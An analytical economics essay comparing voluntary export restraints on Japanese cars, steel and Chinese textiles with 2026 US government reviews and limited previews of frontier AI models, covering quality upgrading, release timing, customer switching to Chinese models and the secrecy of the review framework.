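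Japanese cars might have improved without the restraint. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) compares them with Japanese compact trucks, which were outside the restraint but had faced a 25% tariff since August 1980. Falvey's argument predicts upgrading in the cars and none in the trucks. Feenstra found substantial upgrading in the cars and an ambiguous change in the trucks. This is the best evidence that the restraint contributed to the upgrading, because a general improvement in Japanese manufacturing should have appeared in both.

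The yearly figures are less clear. Quality rose by 1.3% in 1980, before the restraint, and by 7.4% in 1981, but a single earlier year is a weak basis for comparison. In 1985 quality rose by another 3.7%, although Feenstra's estimate of the premium that year was only $256, with a standard error of $492. Either the makers were still releasing improvements they had planned earlier, or some of the growth had nothing to do with the restraint.

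Bryan and Humpage found signs of such a trend. Their index of five options on Japanese cars (automatic transmission, power steering, air conditioning, sunroofs and audio systems) had been rising strongly since 1975, which they attribute to Japanese firms moving up from the cheap end of the market after succeeding there. The index rose clearly above its trend only after 1982. They also estimate that American dealers had, on average, too many Japanese cars in stock during the restraint's first year, so there was little scarcity to encourage upgrading.

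That conflicts with the large increase Feenstra found for 1981. Unlike the other measure, Feenstra's includes size and power and covers only base versions. But carmakers take years to design a new model, so they had probably settled most of the changes in size and power for 1981 before Japan announced the restraint that May.

Japanese firms also kept moving to more expensive cars after Japan's exports had fallen well below the limit. Kim, who attributes most of the rise in Japanese prices to quality, describes how Honda, Toyota and Nissan created the luxury lines Acura, Lexus and Infiniti. Toyota launched the Lexus LS 400 in 1989, and within two years Lexus was outselling Mercedes-Benz in the United States. The restraint probably sped up a change that Japanese firms had already begun, so the 26% rise in quality is better treated as an upper limit on the restraint's effect than as an estimate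 of it.

### Steel and textiles

In some industries, exporters upgrade only by changing their mix of products. A ton of stainless steel costs far more than a ton of ordinary steel rods, so an exporter whose limit is set in tons can upgrade by shipping more stainless steel, without improving any of its products.

Economists measure this change by comparing the average price of imports with an index of the prices of individual products. Suppose a country imports 100 of the basic cars in the earlier example and 100 of the better ones, and a restraint cuts imports to 70 and 90. The average price rises from $7,500 to about $8,813, or 17.5%. An index based on the sales of each car before and after the restraint rises by 13%. The remaining increase, about 4%, comes from the shift towards the better car.

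Boorstein and Feenstra applied this method to 116 categories of steel with average prices from $41 to $2,387 a ton. Under a voluntary agreement that began in 1969, Japan and the European Community limited the tonnage of steel they sent to the United States. In the first year, the average price of imported steel rose by 14.7%, and almost half of that increase came from a shift to more expensive products.

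The agreement broke down in 1971, after the Nixon administration put a 10% surcharge on imports and exporters responded by exceeding their quotas. The mix shifted back towards cheaper steel that year, and the quality index fell by 4.1%. The governments then renewed the agreement, and the index rose by 1.2% and 1.5% in the next two years. Over the whole period to 1973 the index rose by 7.4%, compared with a fall of 1.4% from 1975 to 1978, when there were few restrictions. A steady trend towards better steel is unlikely to explain the rise, because the index fell in 1971.

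American negotiators noticed the upgrading, and the renewed agreement set tighter limits on stainless and tool steel. Exporters also promised to maintain their product mix. Later programmes set quotas for narrow categories of steel, which reduced upgrading but did not end it.

The end of a restraint should have the opposite effect. In January 2005 the United States ended its quotas on many textiles and clothes. Harrigan and Barrows (2009), in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, found that prices of Chinese goods in the formerly restricted categories fell by 38% that year, while prices in unrestricted categories changed little. The quality of imports from China also fell substantially, in the sense that the mix shifted toward cheaper goods. The unrestricted categories serve as a comparison group, as trucks did in Feenstra's study. Because the end date had been set years earlier, the quotas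 did not end in response to prices in 2005.

### How often to release a model

A requested release delay does not limit sales after launch, so it creates no lasting premium on each unit. The closest equivalent to Falvey's mechanism is the limited preview, and its effect ends with general release. If officials limit the number of preview customers but not how much each may use, the developer has a reason to choose the customers who will spend the most.

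A review of each model could have a longer effect because it restricts the release itself. If every release carries an extra cost, the developer can save money by releasing less often and including more improvements each time. A simple economic model shows when this is worthwhile.

Let F be the fixed cost of a release, including testing, launch and any review. Between releases, the product on sale falls further behind what the developer could offer. Let the daily cost of being out of date start at zero and grow by k each day. If the developer releases a model every T days, the daily cost of being out of date averages kT/2, and the total cost per day is

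F/T + kT/2

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2F/k)

Shops use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. Because of the square root, a fourfold increase in F doubles the interval.

Suppose a release costs $18 million and the daily cost of being out of date grows by $10,000 each day after it. The best interval between releases is then 60 days. The table shows how different kinds of review would change that interval. All the figures are invented.

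| Effect of the review | Best interval |
|---|---|
| No review | 60 days |
| Adds $10 million to every release | 75 days |
| Adds $54 million to every release | 120 days |
| Delays every release by 13 days | 60 days |
| Delays every release by one day for each ten days of improvement | 55 days |

A 13-day delay does not change the interval between releases, because its cost grows with the improvement held back. After 60 days of work, the new model is worth $600,000 a day more to the developer than the old one, so the delay costs $7.8 million. After 120 days, the improvement is worth twice as much, so the same delay costs $15.6 million, but it happens half as often. Either way, the delay costs an average of $130,000 per day of work, and the developer saves nothing by waiting to combine two releases.

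Only the fixed part of a review, F, gives developers a reason to make fewer and larger releases. It might include preparing documents, negotiating a list of partners and sending engineers to Washington. It also includes any work on the next model that is lost while staff answer officials' questions. When larger improvements need longer reviews, as in the last row, the developer does better with slightly smaller and more frequent releases.

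A fixed cost also matters much more for minor updates than for major models. With the same k, an update that costs $2 million to release has a best interval of 20 days, and a $10 million review lengthens that to 49 days. For a model that costs $400 million to release, the same review lengthens the interval from 283 days to 286. If reviews are changing release schedules, the first sign should be that developers combine minor updates, while the timing of major models stays about the same.

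There have been too few releases since June 2026 to test this. The timing of any one release could equally reflect a training run, a shortage of computing power or a rival's plans. A better test would compare how often developers update models that need a review with how often they update those that don't.

Measuring the size of each improvement is harder still, because AI has no equivalent of horsepower. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing organisation METR tried to estimate this for the most capable GPT-5.6 model and got 11.3 hours if it counted the model's shortcuts as failures, or more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lower figure put GPT-5.6 about level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, while the higher figure put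 it far ahead of every other model.

### Possible signs in the 2026 releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is in the middle, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives their prices per million output tokens as $30, $15 and $6. Putting three models through one review spreads its fixed cost, which fits the release model. But OpenAI had shown all three to the government before the launch and had been planning to release them openly, so the request to limit access probably isn't why it made three models. Sellers also have an ordinary reason to offer tiers, because a large model costs more to run and customers with simple tasks won't pay for it.

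The prices don't resemble the upgrading in cars either. Sol has the same output price as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, and the other two models are cheaper. An equal premium on every token would have narrowed the relative price gap between the tiers. For instance, if scarcity had added $6 to each price, Sol would have cost three times as much as Luna instead of five times.

OpenAI also gained no advantage from its smaller models during the limited preview. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that the smaller models, Terra and Luna, do not advance the frontier, yet only the approved organisations could use them. If officials had exempted these models, other developers would have had a reason to release their own smaller models separately, before their flagships.

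Anthropic's split between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is a clearer case of designing products around a security risk. Anthropic had made the split by 9 June, three days before the export control directive, so the directive cannot have caused it. The company had its own reasons for the split, which let it sell the model widely while limiting misuse and still give trusted organisations the full version. The government could still have influenced the decision, because Anthropic had been consulting security agencies about access to Mythos since April.

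Offering separate versions to different customers became more useful after the directive. The Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. A company with only one version would have found it harder to restore access in stages. Other developers now have a regulatory reason to offer separate versions, as well as commercial ones. OpenAI already plans to give vetted organisations versions of its models with fewer safeguards.

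A review threshold could also lead developers to keep a model just below it. Because the June order's test for covered models is classified, outsiders can't see how close a model came to the threshold. If the scores were public, researchers could look for a cluster just under it, like the cluster of drug price rises around 4.2% in 1993. A cluster wouldn't by itself show that developers were avoiding review, because they often make smaller models to save on computing.

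A single score could easily mislead about whether a developer held a model back to avoid review. On 13 June an official named the level of Mythos as the threshold for review. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days later. Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, just below the 74.2% of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI had probably finished training Sol by the time of the official's statement, so the score is unlikely to reflect an attempt to stay under the threshold. OpenAI also received the government's request despite the lower score.

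Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately weakened its model's hacking ability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model still scored much higher than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

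The American requests did not apply to Moonshot, which said it made this change to prevent misuse. Moonshot also planned to make the model open-weight. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, suspend their accounts or withdraw the model, so it has to build any lasting protection into the model before release. Moonshot may also have been thinking of Chinese regulators or of foreign customers worried about security. Still, one would expect a developer to respond to a review of cyber capabilities in the same way. Japanese carmakers improved the features that the restraint did not limit, and a developer under review could likewise hold back its model's hacking ability while improving everything else. If an American developer did this after a government request, outsiders would need its earlier training plans to tell whether the request was the cause.

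## Entry and unrestrained suppliers

No American request applied to Moonshot, so it could release Kimi K3.1 Pro when it chose. Unrestrained sellers can take the customers that a restrained seller has to turn away. As they take more of these customers, the restraint limits what buyers can get less, and the restrained seller may permanently lose more of its market.

### Accounting for missing sales

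When a restraint cuts a company's sales, each lost sale has to end up somewhere:

sales lost = extra sales by domestic rivals + extra sales by unrestrained suppliers + purchases nobody makes

Each term is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the restraint.

McElroy, Creamer and Workman (1985), staff at the US International Trade Commission, estimated in *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry* that without the restraint, Americans would have bought as many as 1 million more Japanese cars in 1984 and 618,000 fewer domestic ones. Domestic cars thus replaced about 62% of the lost Japanese sales. The other 380,000 or so buyers chose cars from other countries, bought used cars or went without.

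The estimate of one million is probably high. It accompanies an estimated price increase of $1,300 per Japanese car, about three times the implicit tax that Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes found for that year. Other foreign suppliers' gains are also hard to measure, because imports from Canada and West Germany rose in 1984 while the whole market grew from 8.6 million to 10.7 million cars.

### Japanese factories in the United States

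The restraint applied only to cars shipped from Japan, so a Japanese company could sell as many cars as it liked if it built them in America. Atsumi gives the date each company started building there.

| Company | Preparation | Start of US production |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | Subsidiary set up in 1978 | Cars in 1982 |
| Nissan | Subsidiary set up in July 1980 | Light trucks in 1983, cars in 1985 |
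| Toyota with General Motors | Joint company | 1984 |
| Mazda | Subsidiary set up in January 1983 | September 1987 |
| Toyota alone | Plant announced in December 1985 | 1988 |
| Mitsubishi with Chrysler | Joint company | 1988 |
| Subaru with Isuzu | Joint company | End of 1989 |

The date of Toyota's announcement comes from the Los Angeles Times (1985). Output grew slowly at first and then overtook exports:

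| Million cars | Exports from Japan | Built in the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1.69 | 0.00 | 1.69 |
| 1984 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.99 |
| 1986 | 2.35 | 0.51 | 2.86 |
| 1988 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 2.85 |
| 1990 | 1.88 | 1.32 | 3.20 |
| 1993 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 2.99 |

Exports in 1990 were only 11% higher than in 1982, but total supply was 89% higher. Someone who looked only at exports would have concluded that the restraint was still holding Japanese companies back. Some of the cars in the middle column were sold under American brands, since Mazda's plant also built Fords and Mitsubishi's also built Chryslers.

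Capacity figures are scarcer than output figures. The 1985 Los Angeles Times report *GM, Chrysler to Get at Least One-Third of Increased Exports* put the output of Honda's Ohio plant at 300,000 cars. All the Japanese companies together built only about 254,000 cars in the United States that year, so 300,000 was probably the plant's capacity.

New factories also shrink the scarcity rent. *Vers under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, a modelling study of the car restraint, finds that the restraint's estimated cost is much lower when the model allows companies to start producing inside the United States, because the extra supply lowers the premium.

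### Whether the restraint caused the factories

American Compass, a think tank that supports industrial policy, credits the restraint with eight assembly plants, more than $25 billion of foreign investment in 2022 dollars, and over 100,000 jobs within a decade. It points out that Japanese carmakers had no assembly plants in the United States in 1980, but every major one had a plant there by the early 1990s.

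The early dates don't fit this account well. Honda set up its manufacturing subsidiary three years before the restraint began and was building cars a year after it began, which led Atsumi to conclude that Japanese companies had planned American production before the restraint. Nissan also set up its subsidiary before the restraint, and its first American product was a light truck, which the restraint did not cover. A better explanation for the truck plant is the 25% tariff on imported trucks, which the US government announced in May 1980, two months before Nissan set up the subsidiary.

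However, companies can build a factory because they expect a restraint. The United Auto Workers had been asking for import limits since 1974. Nelson (1996), in *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection*, describes a campaign for both a temporary limit on imports and a law requiring American content in cars sold in the United States. A content law would have forced Japanese companies to build locally even without a limit on exports. So the threat of protection, rather than the 1981 restraint itself, may have caused even the early plants.

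American Compass's argument is stronger for the later plants. Mazda, Mitsubishi, Subaru and Isuzu had small export quotas and wanted to sell more, and an American factory was one way to do that. But the yen also gained 22% against the dollar in the months after September 1985, which made cars from Japan more expensive, and Toyota announced its own plant that December. By the time the last of these plants opened, Japan was exporting hundreds of thousands fewer cars than the limit allowed.

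The restraint probably made companies build factories sooner and on a larger scale, though some of the factories would have been built anyway. Its supporters understate what buyers paid. American Compass puts the cost to consumers at $5.1 billion from 1981 to 1984, counting only Japanese cars. McElroy and colleagues put it at $15.7 billion because they include the price increases on American cars.

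### Hyundai's entry in 1986

South Korea had not agreed to limit its car exports. Hyundai began selling in the United States in 1986 and hoped to sell 100,000 cars in its first year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Japan to Extend Car Export Quotas to ’87* (1986). Two more Korean companies planned to follow in 1987, when total Korean exports might reach 400,000 cars, equal to about 17% of Japan's limit of 2.3 million.

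Japanese carmakers cited Hyundai's arrival as a reason to end the restraint, since they expected Korean cars to take some of their market share. The restraint had plausibly helped Hyundai, because Japanese companies had moved towards more expensive models and buyers had reported trouble finding basic ones, which left room for a new seller of cheap cars. Korean companies were also entering the memory chip market at about this time, while a separate agreement covered Japan's chip exports.

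But the rising yen would have made Korean cars more competitive even without the restraint, which had been in place for five years before Hyundai arrived. An unrestrained supplier needs a suitable product, a factory and dealers before it can take advantage of a limit on its competitors.

### How Japan divided the limit

MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, based each carmaker's first share of the limit on its exports in 1979 and 1980, according to *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*, part of Toyota's official history. A company that had exported few cars in those years therefore got a small quota, however popular its newer cars were.

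Los Angeles Times' *Japan Quotas Draw Mixed Reviews* lists the quotas for two later years:

| Company | Quota from April 1984 (thousand cars) | Quota from April 1985 (thousand cars) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 552 | 617 | 12% |
| Nissan | 487 | 545 | 12% |
| Honda | 372 | 427 | 15% |
| Mazda | 173 | 228 | 32% |
| Mitsubishi | 123 | 194 | 58% |
| Subaru | 76 | 108 | 42% |
| Isuzu | 50 | 120 | 140% |
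| Suzuki | 17 | 61 | 259% |
| Daihatsu | 0 | 0 | – |

In the fourth year of the restraint, the three largest companies still held 76% of the total. The smaller companies complained that the quotas had unfairly limited their growth. In 1985 MITI gave them most of the larger percentage increases, but the three largest still kept 69%.

Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of very small cars, had never exported to the United States and so had no quota. It wanted to start in 1986, but a MITI official said no new company could begin shipping. The restraint kept Daihatsu out, but it did not cover Korean companies, and Hyundai entered the American market that same year.

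The Japanese newspaper Asahi estimated that carmakers earned an average of $2,200 on each car they sold to the United States, so a quota of 10,000 cars was worth about $22 million. The quotas also hurt some American companies. General Motors and Chrysler sold cars made by Isuzu, Suzuki and Mitsubishi under their own names and asked for 364,000 of them in 1985, but MITI planned to allow 284,100.

### Chinese textile quotas

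A restriction costs more than its size suggests if officials give licences to the wrong companies. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) measures this extra cost for Chinese textiles and clothes when the United States, the European Union and Canada ended their quotas in January 2005. Until then, the Chinese government had chosen which companies could export under the quotas, officially based on past exports but partly through political favouritism.

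The study uses 359 products that were under quota in at least one of the three markets and quota-free in at least one other. China's exports of men's cotton pyjamas, for example, faced a quota in the United States and Canada but not in the European Union. A change in Chinese costs or technology should have affected pyjamas for every market. The authors therefore measured the change in trade from 2004 to 2005 and subtracted the corresponding change for products that had been quota-free all along.

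If the licences had gone to the most productive companies, those companies should have gained most when the quotas ended. Like the premium on Japanese cars, the cost of a licence weighs most on cheap goods, and the most productive companies sell at the lowest prices. Instead, they lost ground:

| Type of exporter | Change in market share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Companies already selling that product in that market | −12.2 |
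| Existing exporters adding the product or market | +11.6 |
| Companies that had not exported at all in 2004 | +3.7 |
| Companies that stopped selling it | −3.1 |

New entrants charged about 23% less than existing suppliers. State-owned companies, which were a fifth to a third as productive as private ones, bore most of the losses. The year before the quotas ended, state-owned companies' share was about nine percentage points higher in products under quota than in the same products without one. After the quotas ended, that difference disappeared.

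To separate the harm done by the quotas from the harm done by the way officials handed them out, Khandelwal and colleagues simulated three systems. Average productivity was 1.51 when licences went to well-connected companies, 3.43 when the government auctioned them, and 4.21 with no quotas. Moving from the first system to the second accounts for 71% of the whole improvement:

(3.43 − 1.51) / (4.21 − 1.51) = 0.71

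This percentage depends on the simulation. The authors had no record of how officials allocated licences, so they adjusted the importance of connections in the model until new sellers contributed as much to the fall in prices as they did in the data. Some producers may also have exported before 2005 as illegal subcontractors, under other companies' names, which would make the count of new sellers too high. But the authors calculate that bad allocation would still explain more than half of the gain even if they had overstated the role of new sellers threefold.

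A limited preview of an AI model raises the same problem. When only about 20 organisations can use GPT-5.6, the loss from the delay depends partly on whether those 20 would benefit most from the model. The 71% figure does not apply to AI, however, because a limited preview lasts days or weeks and nobody has measured how well approved customers use a model.

The study also found that most of the newcomers' gain went to companies that already exported something else and only had to add a product or a market. This suggests that such companies are likely to fill a gap. In AI, the equivalent would be an established developer with a new model, rather than a start-up.

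### Customer switching in June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave customers a sudden reason to look for other suppliers. An open-weight model can replace a suspended model much faster than a car factory can replace restricted imports, because any company with enough computing power can run the model. Several data sources cover the weeks around the suspension.

OpenRouter is an American service that lets its 8 million users, mostly engineers, switch among more than 400 models. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than American models.

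A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis*, breaks down OpenRouter's traffic by developer. It counts only tokens users send to a model, which may be why its totals are lower than Nikkei's. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and went offline on the evening of 12 June.

| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
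| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All tokens (trillion) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The table doesn't support the post's conclusion that the GLM models, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, took most of the share Anthropic lost. The other four Chinese developers lost far more share than Anthropic did, and the five together ended the month with 65.8%, slightly less than at the start. Between the second week and the fourth, Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% while OpenAI's grew by about 70%, as one would expect if some customers moved to the other leading American developer. Anthropic's traffic was still more than a fifth higher in the fourth week than in the first, before Fable 5 came out.

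The zeros for Z.ai are also wrong. The same post reports that an older model, GLM-5.1, processed about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would have been nearly 2% of the total.

OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so they are not typical customers. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data on business spending from the expenses company Ramp. Among businesses on Ramp that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that host open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Ramp's economist found that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. In July, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's share rose slightly to 39.7%.

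### What else changed in June

Customers had been moving to Chinese models for months. By Nikkei's count, Chinese models had less than half the OpenRouter traffic of American models at the start of the year but overtook them several times after February. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese in the week of the suspension, most of which passed before Fable 5 went offline.

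Some of the increase Nikkei reports also came too early. In the first week of June, the four largest Chinese developers already had about 16 trillion tokens on the blog's narrower count, well above the level Nikkei's figures imply for the end of May.

Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, during the suspension, and it appeared on OpenRouter on 16 June. On the three full days between Fable 5's withdrawal and that date, customers had a reason to leave Anthropic but no new GLM model to try. GLM traffic on those days was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. Two of the days fell on a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June, then settled at around 330 billion. The release of GLM-5.2 clearly brought in users. There is no sign that the suspension alone sent many to GLM, though it may have made people more willing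 to try the new model.

Price was another reason to switch. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, and Nikkei Asia reported that GLM and Kimi cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models. In late June, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that it had moved much of its AI use to GLM and Kimi because of cost, and said that this and other measures had nearly halved its AI bill. Harvey, a legal technology company that had previously customised American models, later built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

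Token counts also exaggerate the change in business. GLM-5.2 costs less per token than GPT-5.5, but it used about 42,000 tokens for a task on which GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who moved that work from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would add 2.6 times as many tokens to the Chinese total as it removed from the American one. Spending understates the change, because a customer who moves all its work to a model at a twentieth of the price will still spend very little on it. The number of tasks each customer completes with each model would be a better measure than either.

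Finally, OpenRouter has users in many countries, so its data can't show how much American companies switched, despite Nikkei's headline.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect

The textile study suggests a way to separate the suspension from everything else that happened in June. Customers who had used Fable 5 lost a model, and customers who had used only Anthropic's older Opus models did not. Both groups saw the release of GLM-5.2, and both could save money by switching. The effect of the suspension is

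(change among Fable 5 users) − (change among similar customers who had not used it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that Fable 5 users did 4% of their work on Chinese models in early June and 9% in early July, while the share among the other customers rose from 4% to 7%. The suspension would account for only two of the five percentage points, because the other customers' share rose by three points even though they lost nothing. A before-and-after comparison of Fable 5 users alone would wrongly attribute all five points to the suspension.

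Researchers would need to match the groups carefully, because people who try a new model within three days of its release are probably quicker to try other new models too. They could check for this by running the same comparison for May, when neither group had lost a model. If early adopters were already moving to Chinese models faster, the difference in June would partly reflect their habits. Researchers could also look separately at 13 to 15 June, before GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and follow both groups into the autumn to see whether customers returned once Fable 5 was back.

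This comparison misses customers who left because they feared the next order. An Opus user might reasonably worry that Opus would be next, but would still count as part of the unaffected group. Foreign customers had more to fear than American ones because the directive was aimed at them, so comparing foreign and American customers of the same developer would capture some of this effect. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. Such decisions take months, so they would hardly appear in June's data.

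GPT-5.6 is harder to study because nobody outside the testing had used it before the preview, and the approved organisations were not a random sample.

### The unpublished framework and smaller developers

Chinese developers could respond to the events of June by offering their models to more customers. A new American developer has to find out whether the government will want to review its model.

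The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August and discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House three days later. It had no plans to publish the document, which only a select group of companies would see, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework.

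Some of the rulebook's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. This would be a bigger problem for a company with one good model than for one with several.

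The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, and developers disagree about whether that helps them. An open-weight developer trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles than a closed one. But customers may come to prefer models they think the government has approved, and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, they accepted that the government may need to keep some details secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and may "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Senators had written in August to ask for public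 standards so that American companies and their customers could understand the rules (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The September letter gives a plausible reason to expect harm from the secrecy, but it doesn't identify a developer that delayed a model or lost a customer because of it. Its signatories are mainly advocacy groups rather than AI companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) likewise presents the secrecy as an advantage for incumbents, based on who attended the preview. No American developer is known to have faced a restriction in 2026 comparable to Daihatsu's quota of zero under the car restraint.

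### A threshold at the frontier

The complaint about small firms is weaker if the government reviews only the most capable models, because most small companies will never have one that qualifies. Proposals for a permanent system explicitly target large developers. In a letter to the White House in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would require outside assessments only of a "very large frontier developer". Americans for Responsible Innovation also led the September letter, so it evidently sees no conflict between sparing small developers and publishing the rules.

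A high threshold removes the direct cost of a review for companies that fine-tune an existing model or sell an application. It also protects smaller developers from costs that would be minor for a large one. The $10 million review in the earlier invented example would equal a tenth of a $100 million computing budget, but only about 0.1% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

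The companies that matter most for competition at the frontier are those just below it. A developer about to train its first frontier model has to decide how much to spend before it knows whether the model will need a review, what the test measures or how long approval might take. OpenAI and Anthropic have been through the process and know the officials involved. A newcomer could ask the government whether its model was covered, as the June order allows, but by then it would already have paid for much of the development. Investors might also demand a higher return because they can't judge the risk of a delay.

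A public threshold would largely solve this problem, even if the test questions remained secret. Without one, the best way to detect a barrier to entry would be to compare the time from submission to release for a developer's first reviewed model with the time for established developers' models of similar capability. Outsiders can't make that comparison while the government withholds the list of reviewed models.

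## Concentration and coordination among the restrained firms

A restraint can benefit large companies even if it doesn't keep newcomers out. A company that knows its rival can't take on more customers has less reason to keep its own prices low, and the rival can then charge more too. Economists call an arrangement a "facilitating practice" if it helps competitors keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to.

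### How a limit on one firm can raise both firms' profits

Harris's *Why Voluntary Export Restraints are 'Voluntary'* (1984; journal version 1985) and Krishna's *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (1985; journal version 1989) each use a model to explain how a VER can have this effect. In both models, one home firm and one foreign firm make similar products and compete on price.

In Krishna's worked example, production costs nothing and each firm's sales are

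10 − 1.5 × its own price + its rival's price

Without a restraint, each firm charges 5, sells 7.5 units and earns 37.5. If the home firm alone raised its price to 7, its sales would fall to 4.5 and its profit to 31.5, so it keeps its price at 5.

Now suppose the foreign firm agrees to sell no more than 7.5 units, exactly what it sells already.

1. The home firm raises its price to 7, and some of its customers try to switch. At a price of 5, buyers would want 9.5 foreign units, but only 7.5 are available.
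2. The shortage pushes the price of the foreign product up to 6.33.
3. At that price some customers stay with the home firm after all. It sells 5.83 units instead of 4.5 and earns 40.8, more than it did before the restraint.
4. The foreign firm sells the same 7.5 units as before at a higher price and earns 47.5.

These steps follow Harris in letting the home firm set its price first. Krishna instead has both firms choose at the same time. If the foreign firm then charged 6.33, the home firm would do better to undercut it, so the home firm switches unpredictably between a high price and a lower one, while the foreign firm charges a price in between.

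| | No limit | Limit of 7.5, home firm sets its price first | Limit of 7.5, both set prices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home firm's price | 5.00 | 7.00 | 5.22 (81% of the time) or 7.00 (19%) |
| Foreign firm's price | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.65 |
| Home firm's profit | 37.5 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Foreign firm's profit | 37.5 | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| Home firm's average sales | 7.5 | 5.8 | 7.45 |
| Foreign firm's average sales | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

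Both firms earn more in either version, and all of the extra money comes from buyers. The home firm also sells slightly less, so a restraint meant to protect jobs could reduce them. A tariff has a weaker effect on competition because the foreign firm can still sell to any customer willing to pay. Krishna shows that the foreign firm would prefer a VER to a tariff with the same effect on imports, even if the importing government gave it back the tariff revenue.

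The size of the gain depends on how readily buyers switch. If a firm's own price affects its sales *b* times as much as its rival's price does, the home firm's profit rises by this proportion:

1 / (4b² × (b² − 1))

In the example, *b* is 1.5 and profit rises by 9%. Profit nearly doubles when *b* is 1.1, meaning the products are very close substitutes, but rises by only 0.3% when *b* is 3. According to *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?*, which extends Krishna's model, the restraint has no effect if the products are complements, which people buy to use together.

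Other assumptions can reverse the result for the exporter. Karikari (1991), in *On Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are Voluntary*, finds that the result depends on the form of demand and costs and on how firms respond to each other's output. Bjorksten (1994), in *Voluntary Import Expansions and Voluntary Export Restraints in an Oligopoly Model*, finds that a VER harms the exporting country when firms choose their capacity before they set prices.

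The car data are broadly consistent with Harris and Krishna. The table shows the average list price minus the estimated cost of labour and materials, as a share of the price, calculated from the figures in Krishna and colleagues.

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1983 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | 5% | 6% | 7% | 27% |
| Japanese cars | 8% | 13% | 16% | 21% |

Krishna and colleagues conclude that Japanese carmakers competed less vigorously from 1981 to 1983, and that after 1983 both Japanese and American carmakers competed less than before the restraint. But the cost estimates for 1985 are mostly earlier estimates adjusted with wage and price indexes. They probably miss part of the cost of better-equipped cars, which would make margins appear to rise more than they did. The economy was also recovering from a recession, which may have raised margins too.

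### Whether the mechanism applies to AI

The mechanism works only if a restrained firm can't serve customers who leave its rival. A release delay doesn't stop a firm from serving them. While GPT-5.6 was in limited preview, OpenAI could still sell as much GPT-5.5 as its computers could run. If Google had raised its prices that week, its customers could have moved to GPT-5.5 unless they needed something only the newest models could do.

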